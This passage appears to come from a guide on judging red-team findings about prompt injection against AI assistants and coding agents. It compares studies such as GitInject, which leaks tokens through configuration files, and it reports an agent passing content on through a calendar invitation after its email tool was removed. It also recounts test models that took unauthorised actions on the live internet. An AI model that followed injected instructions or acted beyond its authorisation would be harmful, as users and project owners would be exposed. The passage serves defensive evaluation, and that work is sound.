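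| Attacker | Unrealistic for email: reads each reply and tries again | Partly realistic: an old copy of the hidden prompt is enough, but the user must connect the attacker's tool | Realistic: an outsider proposes a change to a project |
| Environment | No tools, mailbox or product harness | Copies during development, real products in the final test | Real agents on real GitHub machines |
| Harm | Two words of text | A malicious command runs | A real token leaks, or a review misses a flaw |
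| Range | One of three adapted attacks worked reliably on chatbots | Average falls from 87% to 26% with other models | Survives paraphrases and two more platforms, but two newer models resist |
| Sample | Huge for the game, tiny for products | 100 cases per assistant, but only ten commands | Five runs per test, with wide ranges stated |
| Date | Mostly a model from June 2023 | Products from 2025, some since changed | 2026, but providers may have responded since |
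| Motive | Game money | Control of a programmer's computer | Credentials and influence over shared software |
| **Existence** | A reason to test current products, not proof about any of them | Shown for the five products tested | Shown for the set-ups tested |
| **Rate** | Unknown for products | About 50% once the tool is connected | High in vulnerable set-ups, unknown across all projects |
| **Harm** | None shown | Potentially serious, no victims shown | Potentially serious, no victims of these tests' attacks shown |

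The Tensor Trust attack has by far the largest sample. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count 415,644 attacks on other players, of which 7.9% succeeded. That rate is very precise, but the game has no mailbox or harness, and a larger sample can't make up for that.

QueryIPI's 50% success rate applies only after a user has connected the attacker's tool. If one user in 1,000 connected it, the attack would succeed against about one user in 2,000. Nobody has measured how many users would connect it, so the published rate can't be turned into an expected number of victims.

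GitInject's finding about configuration files meets the most criteria. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, although the successful paraphrases make such a low rate less likely for the model used to test them. The rate across all projects is harder to estimate because some projects may not let a stranger start the agent, and others may use a model that resists the attack. The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, and the companies may have fixed them since, so a project's owner should rerun the test before relying on the result.

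### When the red team finds nothing

The main worry about a successful attack is that the test was too easy for the attacker, so the test has to include everything that could stop the attack. If no attack succeeds, the test may have been too hard. The test attacker should therefore know at least as much as a real one and have at least as many tries, and the environment must contain everything an attack needs, such as the token that was missing from AgentDojo.

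The range of tests also matters more. The email company would need to test every route by which a stranger's text can reach its assistant, including emails, attachments and calendar invitations.

Testers also need to look for harm in places they didn't expect. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* tested a defence that removed an agent's email tool, and the measured attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. But in one run, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and passed on the content in the invitation. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded a successful defence.

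For a clean result, applying the cause criterion means checking whether the attacks could have found the weakness if it was there. A positive control helps with this check. Kaur proposes a standard form for clean results that includes the control's success rate, the number of independent trials and the strongest claim that the test supports. Few developers publish enough information to complete the form. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

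Clean results can also go out of date when a product gains a feature. During the GitInject study, coding agents began to accept trusted instructions from new kinds of files, including custom commands and tools. A clean test of the old files would not cover the new ones. A lack of interested attackers doesn't make a clean result stronger either, because attackers may become interested later.

### Choosing the next test

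A company can often settle a specific doubt without repeating the whole exercise:

| Doubt | Cheapest useful test |
|---|---|
| The scorer may be wrong | Read a random sample of the logs, including some failures |
| The cause is unclear | Rerun the attack with one change, such as the route or the label on the text |
| The attacker had too much help | Repeat it from an outsider's account, without hidden information and with a limit on attempts |
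| The simulator left something out | Rerun it on a disposable live copy, with dummy secrets and the owner's consent |
| Success may not lead to harm | Grade the saved logs by severity, then let the action finish on dummy data |
| The attack may depend on one wording or model | Try ten paraphrases, then the other models that the product might use |
| There were too few runs | Repeat the attack in fresh sessions |
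| The version is old | Run the original attack on the current product, then adapt it if it fails |
| Nobody may want to use the attack | Search the product's logs for similar attempts and estimate what a success would earn |
| A clean result may reflect weak attacks | Run the same attacks on a version with a known flaw |
| The model may have recognised the test | Compare a realistic mailbox with an obviously invented one |

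Reading the logs should usually come first because it needs no new runs. Further runs are often cheap. The 410 runs in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* cost less than $15 in total, and in *GitInject* even an attack designed to run up the project owner's bill cost only $1.11 per run. Engineers' time will probably cost more than running the model, especially if they have to build a realistic environment.

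A company checking a red-team finding may not need a fully live system straight away. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* orders test environments from least to most realistic: recorded conversations, tools imitated by a model, isolated tools, real software in a sealed container, and live services. The company can choose the least realistic environment that still includes whatever it doubts. It can test whether a model obeys a sentence by sending the sentence straight to the model, but to test a file permission it needs software that enforces that permission.

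Testers can answer many questions about permissions and files by using sealed containers. *AgentCanary* gives an agent a working Linux system with local mail and web services, so its commands really run but can't reach anyone outside. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) runs Claude Code and other ready-made agents in their normal software, confines their changes to a temporary workspace and simulates any effect on the outside world. Neither approach would reveal a rule that exists only on the live platform, such as the GitHub setting that kept an outsider's attack from starting.

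Live tests need network restrictions as well as dummy secrets. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes an incident in which Anthropic was testing unreleased models without their usual cyber safeguards. The models took unauthorised actions on the live internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured or deliberately connected to it. Dummy secrets would not have prevented this. Testers must block connections that the test doesn't need and confirm the block before the agent starts.

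### Can strict criteria become an excuse?

A company could use the eight criteria to dismiss almost any warning, because no early finding will meet them all. An outsider who reports a flaw may be unable to supply the missing evidence, since only the company can see its filters, logs and hidden instructions. Requiring the outsider to provide that evidence would reward the company for keeping it secret.

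The criteria only help to estimate how likely a finding is to be right. How sure the company must be before it acts depends on the cost of a fix and the cost of waiting. If it fixes the problem now, it pays for the fix even if the warning turns out to be false. If it tests first, it pays for the test, and it also suffers any harm that occurs in the meantime. When the test is reliable and the fix works, fixing now is cheaper if:

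```
(1 − p) × F  <  T + p × H × t
```

Here *p* is the probability that the product has the weakness. *F* is the cost of the fix, including lost features, and *T* is the cost of the test. *H* is the expected harm per month if the weakness is real, and *t* is the length of the test in months. The left side is the expected waste from an unnecessary fix, and the right side is the expected cost of testing first.

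Suppose the email company thinks a warning has a 20% chance of being right, and expects $10,000 of harm a month if it is. A test would take half a month and cost $500, so testing before acting has an expected cost of $500 + 0.2 × $10,000 × 0.5, or $1,500. A change of settings that costs $300 has an expected waste of 0.8 × $300, or $240, so the company should make it immediately. Removing a feature worth $30,000 has an expected waste of $24,000, so the company should test first. But if attackers send a hundred times as many malicious emails, the expected cost of testing first rises to $100,500, and the company should remove the feature immediately. The evidence that the weakness exists is equally uncertain in all three cases.

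Real fixes vary just as widely in how much they disrupt ordinary work. In *GitInject*, the one-line change that protects the token did not affect ordinary reviews, so a project has no good reason to wait for better evidence before making it. When the researchers also limited the agent's tools and removed files that could carry instructions, only two of the nine attacks still worked, but the agent could complete only four of its five ordinary tasks. Restricting automatic reviews to people on a trusted list stopped the last two attacks but left the agent able to complete only three tasks. A project that relies on outside contributors might reasonably want more evidence before adding that restriction.

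The same reasoning applies to releasing a new product. In Kaur's example, where an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the regulator should approve the model only if the odds of it being unsafe are at most 1 to 100. A doubtful finding that raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 0.5% to 2% should therefore stop the release, even though the model is still 98% likely to be safe.

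Cline's 39-day delay is harder to defend. Even if the company had doubted Khan's private report, it could have switched the agent off while it checked.

Publication can force a company to act, but it also gives other people the attack. In the password game, when players returned within a week of a successful attack on their account, they changed their defence 78% of the time. Afterwards, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. But of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23.2% used text that the attacker had earlier received from someone else. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest testing whether a report that describes the technique without the full text of the attack would still help defenders as much while reducing reuse.

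A company can make the criteria harder to abuse by deciding in advance which result will lead to which fix. Kaur recommends that developers record these rules before they test a model for release. If a warning concerns an existing product, the company could also restrict the affected feature while it investigates, for example by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends an email. It could keep the restriction until test results justify lifting it, so that a delay in testing no longer leaves customers exposed.
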